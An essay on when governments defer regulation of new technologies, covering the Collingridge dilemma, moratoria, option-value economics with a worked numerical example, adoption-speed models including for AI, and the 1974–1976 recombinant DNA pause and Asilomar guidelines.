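# Deferring Regulation of New Technologies: The Historical Record and Its Costs

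## What it means to defer regulation

Deferring regulation means deciding to postpone a binding rule, usually to gather evidence first. Governments often do this with new technologies, because in the early years nobody knows much about the effects and a bad rule can itself do damage. They did it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that turned out to destroy ozone), the commercial internet and social media. Since 2023 they have also postponed rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that regulating too quickly constrains innovation or drives it abroad, while regulating too slowly leaves citizens exposed to harm, and he finds many recent examples of both.

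To defer regulation is to consider a rule and decide to leave the question open. Deferral differs from neglect, in which a legislature never considers the rule, and from rejection, in which it concludes that the rule would do more harm than good. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention, for instance, rejected a proposed moratorium on gene drives (genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population), a decision that Ali, in *The Science and Politics of Moratoria*, welcomes as sensible science. Missing evidence is not the only reason to defer. Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) observe in *The Law of “Not Now”* that American agencies have limited resources and must set priorities, which gives them a good deal of legal room to postpone action even where delay may endanger public health.

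Deliberate obstruction is harder to identify, because people who want no rule at all can also ask for another study. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gives climate change as an example. Scientists had understood the basic mechanism for more than a century, and in his judgement interests opposed to controls fabricated most of the later controversy. But he also says that sincere disagreement and self-interested advocacy tend to appear together when researchers identify a new way of causing harm, so observers at the time may struggle to tell them apart. One reasonable test is whether those asking for delay can name a finding that would end it.

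The test also applies to halts. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, studied twelve historical moratoria and sorted them by purpose. Some buy time to assess a risk, some mark a position in a conflict of principle, and some serve as bargaining tools. A halt based on moral objection may continue regardless of new data, in which case "waiting for evidence" does not describe it accurately.

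### Who pays for the wait

Waiting for evidence can mean two different policies. In permissive deferral, the government postpones regulation while the technology stays in use and spreads. In restrictive deferral, someone halts all or part of the technology while researchers study it.

| Case | Deferral | During the wait | Who carried the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Restrictive | Scientists halted some experiments | Researchers, and patients who might have had treatments sooner |
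| CFCs | Mostly permissive | Most production continued | People exposed to more ultraviolet light, many of them decades later |
| Early internet | Permissive | Online services grew with few rules of their own | People harmed by what others posted or sold |
| Social media | Permissive | Platforms kept adding users | Users whom the services harmed, minors among them |
| Dangerous pathogens | Restrictive, in part | The US government stopped funding certain experiments | Laboratories, and anyone the results would have protected |
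| Gene drives | Restrictive in effect | Developers held back from release in the wild | People at risk from diseases the technique might suppress |
| Frontier AI | Permissive | Companies kept releasing models | People exposed to failures and misuse |

The labels don't show which policy was right, but they help explain why permissive deferral is politically easier. Parson notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. A company still selling its product has little reason to hurry the study along, whereas a laboratory under a halt wants an answer soon. But restrictive deferral also harms people who will probably never find out, such as a patient who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed.

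### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why regulation is hard to time comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harms exist or are coming and are able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

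Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes it, changing how people designed and used cars would have been simple in 1908, but no one could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Now the effects are well known, but the system is very hard to change. Collingridge called the early difficulty the prediction horn of the dilemma and the later one the control horn.

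The process between 1908 and now is entrenchment, in which investment, habits, dependence, law and political power build up around a technology until changing it is difficult and expensive. Collingridge stressed interdependence. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) describes his picture as a web in which technologies come to rely on one another, so that altering one means altering many.

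*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes other explanations from Collingridge's less-read work. Competition leads rival firms or countries to concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring alternatives. Experts can become dogmatic, especially when the organisations that commission them have a stake in the answer. Mistakes in large-scale technologies are slow and expensive to undo because of long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge traced this in tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

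His oddest mechanism is the "hedging circle". Electricity planners forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand rises as forecast. The planners conclude that they were right to build, and investing in efficiency or small local plants looks like the risky choice.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He expected prediction to keep failing, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct later. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can repair at little expense. This favours many small power stations over a few giant ones, low fixed costs where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, and keeping several technical options open. He accepted that such flexibility is usually expensive.

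Croy objects that nobody can judge whether the expense is worth it without the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could estimate the cost of monitoring it. The mistakes might also be rare or trivial, and some problems are urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach. Croy more modestly advises developers to keep some corrigible options among those they pursue and to predict what they can, which is often more than Collingridge allowed. For example, the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

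That amendment seems fair, and it also applies to deferral itself, since some decisions to wait are easier to correct than others. A one-year delay in regulating a product with a few thousand users is easy to correct, but a delay during which millions of people reorganise their work around the product is harder to correct, even if both are announced in the same way.

### Is entrenchment inevitable?

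Regulators don't always fail, as the dilemma would imply if it were a fixed law. Parson argues this from cases. Many new technologies cause harm through familiar flows of energy and material, so regulators can understand the risk even when the machine is new. Supporters of control often lose the first one or two disputes over such risks, but they start to win as the activity grows and engineers demonstrate cleaner methods. Cars, for example, did become cleaner, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road.

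Civilian nuclear power is a better test, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma most strongly. Parson considers its operating record a success and credits the institutions around it. A small number of technically competent organisations run the plants, safety systems back one another up, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. His verdict excludes the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of material for weapons, and he concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters. Scientific research is another favourable setting for control, since public funders can attach conditions or withhold money before a product exists.

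The dilemma is more severe in the cases Parson considers difficult, which include newly discovered mechanisms of harm, such as the effect of CFCs on ozone; technologies whose risks depend on how people use them, such as smartphones and social media; and loosely defined fields such as artificial intelligence, where one name covers many activities with different risks.

Research on "lock-in", economists' near-equivalent of entrenchment, supports the view that it can be escaped. *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996) uses the electric vehicle to examine several ways out, including regulation, a crisis in the existing technology, niche markets and new scientific results. Pearson (2016) adds that escape usually takes strategic action by firms or governments, and cites the British switch to natural gas as a change that earlier experimentation had prepared. *If Innovation in AI Systematically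 Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that the dilemma comes from human decisions and institutions and is not a universal constant. It is a position paper in favour of the EU's AI Act and mostly asserts the point. Parson's cases are better evidence for it.

So entrenchment varies in speed and strength, and institutions account for much of the variation. But this doesn't show that late control is easy. Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime. The dilemma also gives regulators no way to predict when a technology will become hard to control. As Liebert and Schmidt remark, Collingridge was never very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late".

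### Precaution, moratoria and expiry dates

Irreversibility is the degree to which something cannot be undone at all, whereas entrenchment makes it expensive to change. The extinction of a species is the extreme case. Investments and rules can also be partly irreversible. For example, a factory that spends heavily to meet a standard does not get the money back if the standard is later removed. Keeping a choice open until more is known therefore has its own value, which economists call option value, and this can favour either waiting or acting.

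The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to uncertainty about serious harm. Its weak form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is not in itself a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. This removes one argument for permissive deferral but leaves others, including cost. The strong form, which a group of scientists and activists set out in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. In practice, this makes restrictive deferral the default. Critics of the strong form, notably Cass Sunstein, reply that halting a technology can also cause serious harm, so the principle, taken literally, forbids halting it as well as proceeding. The weak form avoids this objection but gives much less guidance.

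A moratorium can temporarily halt either an activity or the making of rules about it, and these are nearly opposite policies. In 1974, scientists halted an activity when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments. The moratorium Congress passed in 1998 was on rules, and it barred new taxes on internet access for three years.

A moratorium can end on a date or when certain conditions hold. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) discusses a proposed halt on large-scale attempts to cool the planet until there is enough knowledge to support a decision and an adequate system to govern the result. The article defends the vagueness of these conditions, arguing that nobody can specify them precisely in advance. But Biniaz and Bodansky, writing for Just Security in 2025, warned that such a halt would be hard to unwind, and that people tend to remember moratoria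 as stricter than their actual terms. Their example is a 2010 decision under the biodiversity convention, which was a non-binding invitation to consider guidance against climate-related geoengineering.

Preemption means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from making or enforcing their own rules. If the US Congress preempts the states and sets a national standard, it has regulated, but if it preempts them without setting one, it has deferred regulation in all fifty states, and no one can observe how different state rules would have worked.

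A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must then win a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it. The clause can apply to a law that restricts a technology or to one that bans regulating it, and in either case it gives the legislature an occasion to review the evidence.

### Four questions for each case

The cases differ too much for a single score, but the same questions fit all of them:

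1. What did people know when they deferred the decision?
2. What study did anyone carry out during the delay?
3. What changed in the world meanwhile?
4. What did later action cost, compared with earlier action?

The question about study identifies deferrals in which nobody gathered the evidence. The question about the world must cover both entrenchment and changes that made control easier, such as cheaper substitutes. Comparing the costs requires an estimate of what would have happened had the government decided differently. Nobody can observe that outcome, so people assume one that fits their preferences. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe how advocates of light regulation credit the hands-off policies of the 1990s with creating online commerce, while advocates of precaution link the lack of rules for social media to a mental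 health crisis and democratic decline.

It is hard to establish what people knew at the time, because everyone who reads the old documents knows how the story ended. People quote the warnings that came true for decades and forget equally confident ones that came to nothing, so the past looks more foreseeable than it was. Good outcomes also mislead. Recombinant DNA research resumed under new safety rules and no catastrophe followed, which may show that the scientists assessed the risk well. Parson allows that they may instead have known too little to assess it at all, taken a dangerous step and been lucky. The outcome fits both explanations, so the only useful evidence is what the scientists wrote beforehand, including how far they disagreed.

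## How the value of waiting is calculated

Since the 1970s, economists have tried to work out when the benefits of waiting for evidence outweigh the drawbacks. They started from a result that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry published the same year. Both publications showed that an irreversible choice should need a stronger justification when the people making it will know more later.

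The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic material that nobody has examined. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of clearing the forest with the average value of keeping it forever. But clearing can't be undone, while a government that keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, once biologists know more. Clearing it now is therefore justified only if farming is worth more than the forest's average value plus whatever the government would gain by choosing later.

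Waiting can have value even for someone who cares only about average returns. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 2 or nothing, with equal odds. Going ahead today gains nothing on average. Someone who can wait to learn the outcome pays the 1 only if the project will return 2, and so gains one half on average, less the cost of delay.

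The original result covers yes-or-no choices and choices whose benefits rise in proportion to the amount done. Economists dispute how far it extends to other questions of degree, such as how much of a technology to allow. Larry Epstein argued in 1980 that it often fails for such questions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that earlier writers mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one such exception, which occurs when people are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption over time.

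### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is either good (probability 0.7) or bad (probability 0.3). Each period of use is worth +100 if it is good and −150 if it is bad. There are two periods, weighted equally. The regulator can permit the technology now (permissive deferral) or halt it for one period of study (restrictive deferral). The numbers are invented, but the structure fits most of the historical cases.

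A period of use is worth N = (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 150) = 25 on average. The expected harm from the bad state is L = 0.3 × 150 = 45 per period. A regulator who knew when to stop use would avoid this harm.

Permitting now earns N in the first period. Assume for now that use always reveals whether the technology is good or bad. The regulator then leaves a good technology in use and tries to withdraw a bad one, succeeding with probability q, which saves qL on average. Permitting now is therefore worth 2N + qL, or 50 + 45q.

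Halting earns nothing in the first period, because no one uses the technology while researchers study it. With probability r, they learn whether it is good or bad, and the regulator then permits a good technology or bans a bad one, which is worth N + L = 70. If they learn nothing, the regulator permits it in the second period, because it is still worth 25 on average. Halting is therefore worth N + rL, or 25 + 45r.

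| Policy | If good | If bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now, withdrawal impossible (q = 0) | +200 | −300 | 50 |
| Permit now, withdrawal certain (q = 1) | +200 | −150 | 95 |
| Halt, study reveals the truth (r = 1) | +100 | 0 | 70 |
| Halt, study reveals nothing (r = 0) | +100 | −150 | 25 |

Halting is better when (r − q)L is greater than N. Here, r must exceed q by more than 25/45, or about 0.56. If study is certain to reveal the truth, the break-even value of q is 0.44, so a regulator with more than a 44% chance of withdrawing a bad technology should permit it now and watch. If study without use reveals nothing, halting is never better, even when release is completely irreversible. The OECD also makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

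Collingridge's dilemma enters the calculation through q, which falls as a technology becomes entrenched.

The assumption that use always reveals a bad technology is generous, because harm can take decades to appear or can fall on people whom nobody is monitoring. Let s be the chance that a period of use reveals a bad technology. Permitting now is then worth 2N + sqL, because the regulator must both notice the harm and be able to act on it. Suppose q is 0.8. If use always exposes the harm, permitting is worth 86, well above the 70 for a fully informative halt. If use exposes it only half the time, permitting is worth 68, slightly less than the halt. Because s and q are multiplied, monitoring and the power to withdraw are each worth little without the other. A government that permits a technology but funds no research into its effects is choosing to keep s low.

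Many regulators can also permit a limited trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, adds this option to the usual choice between committing and waiting. The trial costs something, but the firm learns things about its own operations that it could not learn by waiting. In this section's example, suppose that only use reveals the truth (r = 0), that withdrawal is impossible (q = 0) and that the regulator permits the technology for a tenth of users in the first period. If the technology is good, the total is 10 + 100. If it is bad, the trial users lose 15 in each period and no one else is harmed. The average is 68, against 50 for full permission and 25 for a halt. This result assumes that the harm stays within the trial, which is a poor assumption for anything that reproduces or spreads.

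The answer depends heavily on the starting probability that the technology is good. At 0.8, N would be 50 and L would be 30, so no values of r and q could justify a halt. At 0.6, N would be zero, and halting would be better whenever study is more likely to reveal the truth than the regulator is to manage a withdrawal. A disagreement of ten percentage points about a technology that nobody has used yet is enough to change the answer, and experts often differ by more.

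A longer time horizon strengthens the case for waiting. With ten periods instead of two, a one-period halt that reveals the truth is worth 9 × 70 = 630, while permitting now is worth 250 + 405q. Permitting now is therefore better only if q exceeds 0.94, up from 0.44 with two periods. If the halt stays short and the study works, the loss from waiting is small compared with the harm of being stuck with a bad technology for many periods.

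Halting will usually look like a mistake afterwards, even when it is the right decision. In this example, the technology turns out to be good seven times in ten, and in those cases society loses 100 for nothing by halting. The legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, in *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, makes the general point that uncertainty about how the world will turn out is separate from error in measuring costs and benefits. A disappointing result therefore does not show that the agency miscalculated.

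### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists have two definitions of option value, which developed separately and which people often confuse. Environmental economists use quasi-option value, which came from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, with later work by Michael Hanemann. It is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Investment economists use the Dixit-Pindyck value, after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. It is the extra value of being able to wait and learn, compared with having to decide now or never.

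In the example, the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value differ when r = 1 and q = 0. Waiting is worth 70 with learning and 25 without it, so the quasi-option value is 45. The best plan is worth 70 when waiting is possible. When it isn't, the best plan is to permit now, which is worth 50, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 20.

A regulator committed to a halt should pay up to 45 for the study, because the halt is worth only 25 without it. A regulator who could still permit the technology should pay no more than 20, because at a higher price permission becomes the better choice.

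Traeger shows that the quasi-option value, 45 in this example, must be added to the value of going ahead later without having learned anything, which he calls the simple option value, before it is compared with the value of permitting now. The simple option value here is 25, so the regulator should wait, because 45 + 25 = 70 is more than the 50 from permitting now. Comparing 45 alone with 50 would wrongly favor permitting now. Quasi-option value can also be positive when waiting is a bad idea. With a 0.8 chance that the technology is good, it is still 30, although permitting now is worth 100 and waiting only 80. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then zero, which makes it the safer guide for a yes-or-no decision.

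There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a far larger effect. They valued the loss of a year in which to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for cleaner water. Neither study concerns a new technology, so both are weak evidence about the cases here.

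### Rules are hard to undo as well

In the example, release is the irreversible step, but regulation has irreversible steps too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied pollution that accumulates while scientists are still learning how harmful it is. Society may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution-control equipment, because that money can't be recovered if the pollution proves harmless.

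Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes early regulation as having a sunk cost, which cannot be recovered, and a "sunk benefit", which is the permanent damage it avoids. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Ignoring the sunk cost makes early regulation look too attractive, while ignoring the sunk benefit makes it look too unattractive. Which error is larger depends on the case. Pindyck also summarises an earlier model by Kolstad, which found that faster learning calls for lower emissions today if the cost of the policy is recoverable. If part of that cost is sunk, faster learning could call for either lower or higher emissions.

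Pindyck's model shows how strong the argument for delay can be. The social cost of each unit of pollution drifts unpredictably, and society can pay a sunk cost at any time to end emissions permanently. Under certainty, society should act as soon as the harm avoided equals the cost. Under uncertainty, the threshold rises by a factor that grows with the uncertainty. With a 4 per cent interest rate, no trend in the social cost and yearly volatility of 20 per cent, the factor is 2, so the expected harm avoided must be twice the cost before regulating is worthwhile. This version of the model assumes an all-or-nothing policy whose whole cost is sunk, so it suits a mandate to rebuild factories better than a reporting requirement.

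The worked example can include both problems. If a halt forces companies to spend money that they can't recover, that cost is subtracted from the value of halting. With r = 1 and q = 0, the halt is worthwhile only if the sunk cost is below 20, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value again. If there is also a chance k that the halt stays in place after the study has cleared the technology, halting is worth 70(1 − k), which falls below 50 once k passes 0.29. So a regulator who thinks a temporary halt has a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent should permit the technology, even though nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

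The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* bases its case for deferring regulation on this kind of irreversibility. The centre, at Utah State University, was responding to a 2023 White House draft that proposed real options analysis for "some situations", such as rules about endangered species. The centre wanted agencies to use the method widely because it considers almost all regulation hard to reverse. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4 per cent of US regulations have never been updated. It also notes that Congress repeatedly extended the Patriot Act, although the act had an expiry date.

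The Deloitte figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule may go unchanged either because it can't be changed or because it still works. The Patriot Act is a more worrying example for anyone who relies on sunset clauses to keep k low. The centre says that the method doesn't always favour waiting, since a rule's expected benefit can exceed the value of delay.

The case for waiting is weaker when a rule is actually easy to repeal. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, treat a rule as an experiment that comes with an option to abandon it, though they observe that American judges have been sceptical of counting this as a benefit. On this view, a cheap, reversible rule can, much like the limited trial, reveal things that are hard to discover until somebody has to comply, such as the cost of compliance.

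### Slow adoption while society learns

The two-period example treats permission as a single decision. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Each of these sectors also has a chance η of being unable to switch back, which is the same idea as 1 − q in the two-period example.

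Society learns about the risk of disaster only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology. Suppose the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and that such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

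In slightly simplified notation, let A be the old technology's output in a sector and B the new one's, growing at rates a and b. Let ρ be the rate at which society discounts the future, m the current probability of a disaster, λ its arrival rate if it is coming, and d the damage as a multiple of B. The sector should switch when

B − A > mλη × [A/(ρ − a) + (d − 1)B/(ρ − b)].

The left side is today's gain from switching. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the old technology's future output plus any future damage in excess of what the new technology still produces. When the two technologies are equally productive, the left side is zero and no sector should switch. As B's productivity advantage grows and m falls, the least dangerous sectors switch first, and the rest follow at an increasing pace.

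In an illustrative calculation, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, society discounts the future at 4 per cent, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

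The paper's most surprising claim is that a better technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology can do more damage. And when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a few years' delay loses little of it. With these numbers, however, the formula implies that the faster-growing technology should get its first users sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, while the later, more dangerous sectors should wait longer to adopt it.

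The claim also depends on damage exceeding the technology's output. For sectors where damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption, although gradual adoption is still best. So the model doesn't show that powerful technologies in general should spread slowly.

Without regulation, companies adopt too early because they count only the damage they bear themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be terrible for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A uniform tax can slow adoption but doesn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which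 low-damage sectors choose freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than no policy if companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

The 40 and 60 years deserve little weight as forecasts because the initial risk is double a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, and the paper stresses how uncertain all the inputs are. The assumption about learning matters more. If using a technology reveals how it goes wrong, holding back its use also holds back that knowledge, as in the case of r = 0. The paper acknowledges that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

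### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by doing and learning by waiting. A company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up produces information, and so does waiting at a constant scale, since some side effects take years to appear. New evidence can also change the interpretation of earlier results.

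The company is keener to scale up than society would like, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator cannot tell how much more it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit rather than a tax on scale, a permanent cap or a more complicated scheme. The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology herself, using only the information she has, and makes that path a ceiling. The company can do as it likes below the ceiling and pays nothing, and the ceiling moves as evidence comes in.

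Their first theorem is that this policy gives society the best possible worst-case outcome, across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator's own best path, because the company may know nothing that she doesn't. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit never delivers less. A company biased towards speed will stay below the limit only if it has a strong reason for caution, such as private bad news or the hope of learning more before it commits, and any reason strong enough to slow such a company also justifies going slower from society's point of view.

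The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. Regulators often announce a rule and later prefer another, and companies that expect this may act strategically to influence the revision. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that offers the guarantee in the first theorem. Other policies with that guarantee impose the same ceiling but add payments below it, and at some point the regulator would want to change those payments.

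Both results still hold when the model is extended so that waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. But they rest on the strong assumptions that the technology is simply good or bad and that the regulator can measure its scale and enforce the ceiling perfectly. The guarantee is about the worst case, so a regulator who knew more about the company might do better on average with a different policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

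### Lobbying and doubtful evidence

In both models, companies never profit from a technology once it has proved harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that companies bear enough of the damage to switch back voluntarily after a disaster if they can. Koh and Sanguanmoo make the company's payoff rise and fall with society's, so the company can at best break even if the technology turns out to be harmful. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but they exclude companies that keep profiting from products they know to be dangerous. Such companies have a strong incentive to fight regulation, and governments that defer regulation will often have to deal with them.

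Lobbying changes values that the models treat as fixed. A company that sells its product during a permissive deferral can spend the revenue on keeping the product legal, which lowers q. It can also fund research that makes the evidence less clear, which lowers s during a permissive deferral and r during a halt. In the worked example with q = 0, lowering r below 0.56 makes permission the better choice in the model, even though the technology is no safer. Companies may also lobby for a halt, since a company with an established product gains when regulators halt a rival's.

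The example also assumes that a study either finds the truth or finds nothing, but real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a halt always produces a verdict, the verdict is correct with probability x regardless of the kind of technology, and the regulator follows it. Halting is then worth 115x − 45. A perfect study gives 70, but one that is right 80 per cent of the time gives only 47, less than the 50 from permitting an irreversible technology immediately. Halting is better than permitting it only if the study is right more than about 83 per cent of the time. Early research on a new hazard may not be that reliable, especially if someone is funding efforts to confuse it.

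Courts can give doubtful evidence even more weight. In *An Options Approach to Agency Rulemaking*, Lee (2013) discusses *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a 2011 decision in which a US appeals court applied a demanding standard to a financial regulator's economic analysis. He warns that many potentially efficient rules may fail under that standard because agencies lack the hard data to refute speculative objections. Raising an objection takes much less work than refuting it, so the party that prefers delay has an advantage unrelated to the value of information.

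The option to regulate later has value only if somebody can use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work in which a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act, a limit to the possible loss and a genuine decision to make later. A legislature that postpones a rule with no date for reconsidering it, no study under way and an industry growing stronger each year may satisfy none of these conditions. If so, waiting has no option value under the calculations above.

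The models also add everyone's gains and losses together, so a halt worth 70 on average ranks above permission worth 50, regardless of who gains and who loses from the wait.

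## The recombinant DNA pause, 1974 to 1982

In 1974, a group of scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had studied the risks. The technique involves cutting a piece of DNA out of one organism and splicing it into another, often a bacterium, which then copies the new DNA each time it divides. The pause was a restrictive deferral, and the scientists who called for it bore much of the immediate burden because the experiments were their own.

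Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The concern began when his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, and her instructor telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people. Berg consulted other scientists and, that autumn, postponed putting the genes into *E. coli* (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

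Over the next two years the technique became much easier. Researchers found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

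### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also wanted researchers to think carefully before splicing in other animal DNA, but did not ask them to stop.

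The signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would delay or end some worthwhile research. They said it should last until the hazards were better assessed or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to oversee experiments on the risks and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

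Some scientists resented the request. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that it was pompous. But everyone observed the moratorium, according to both *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with very little data. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, promoted the most useful new idea, biological containment. If researchers used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an escape would matter much less. This gave the participants an alternative to banning an experiment or relying on the laboratory's doors and filters.

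On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause, with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the work to resume without such detailed restrictions.

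Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
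| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Adding antibiotic resistance to the more virulent human pathogens | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, or with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The organisers called the risk levels interim and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more. They also listed what they needed to find out, starting with how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Molecular biologists did not usually study these questions, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

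The pause called for in the letter had lasted seven months. An NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and requirements for biological containment.

### Cambridge and Congress

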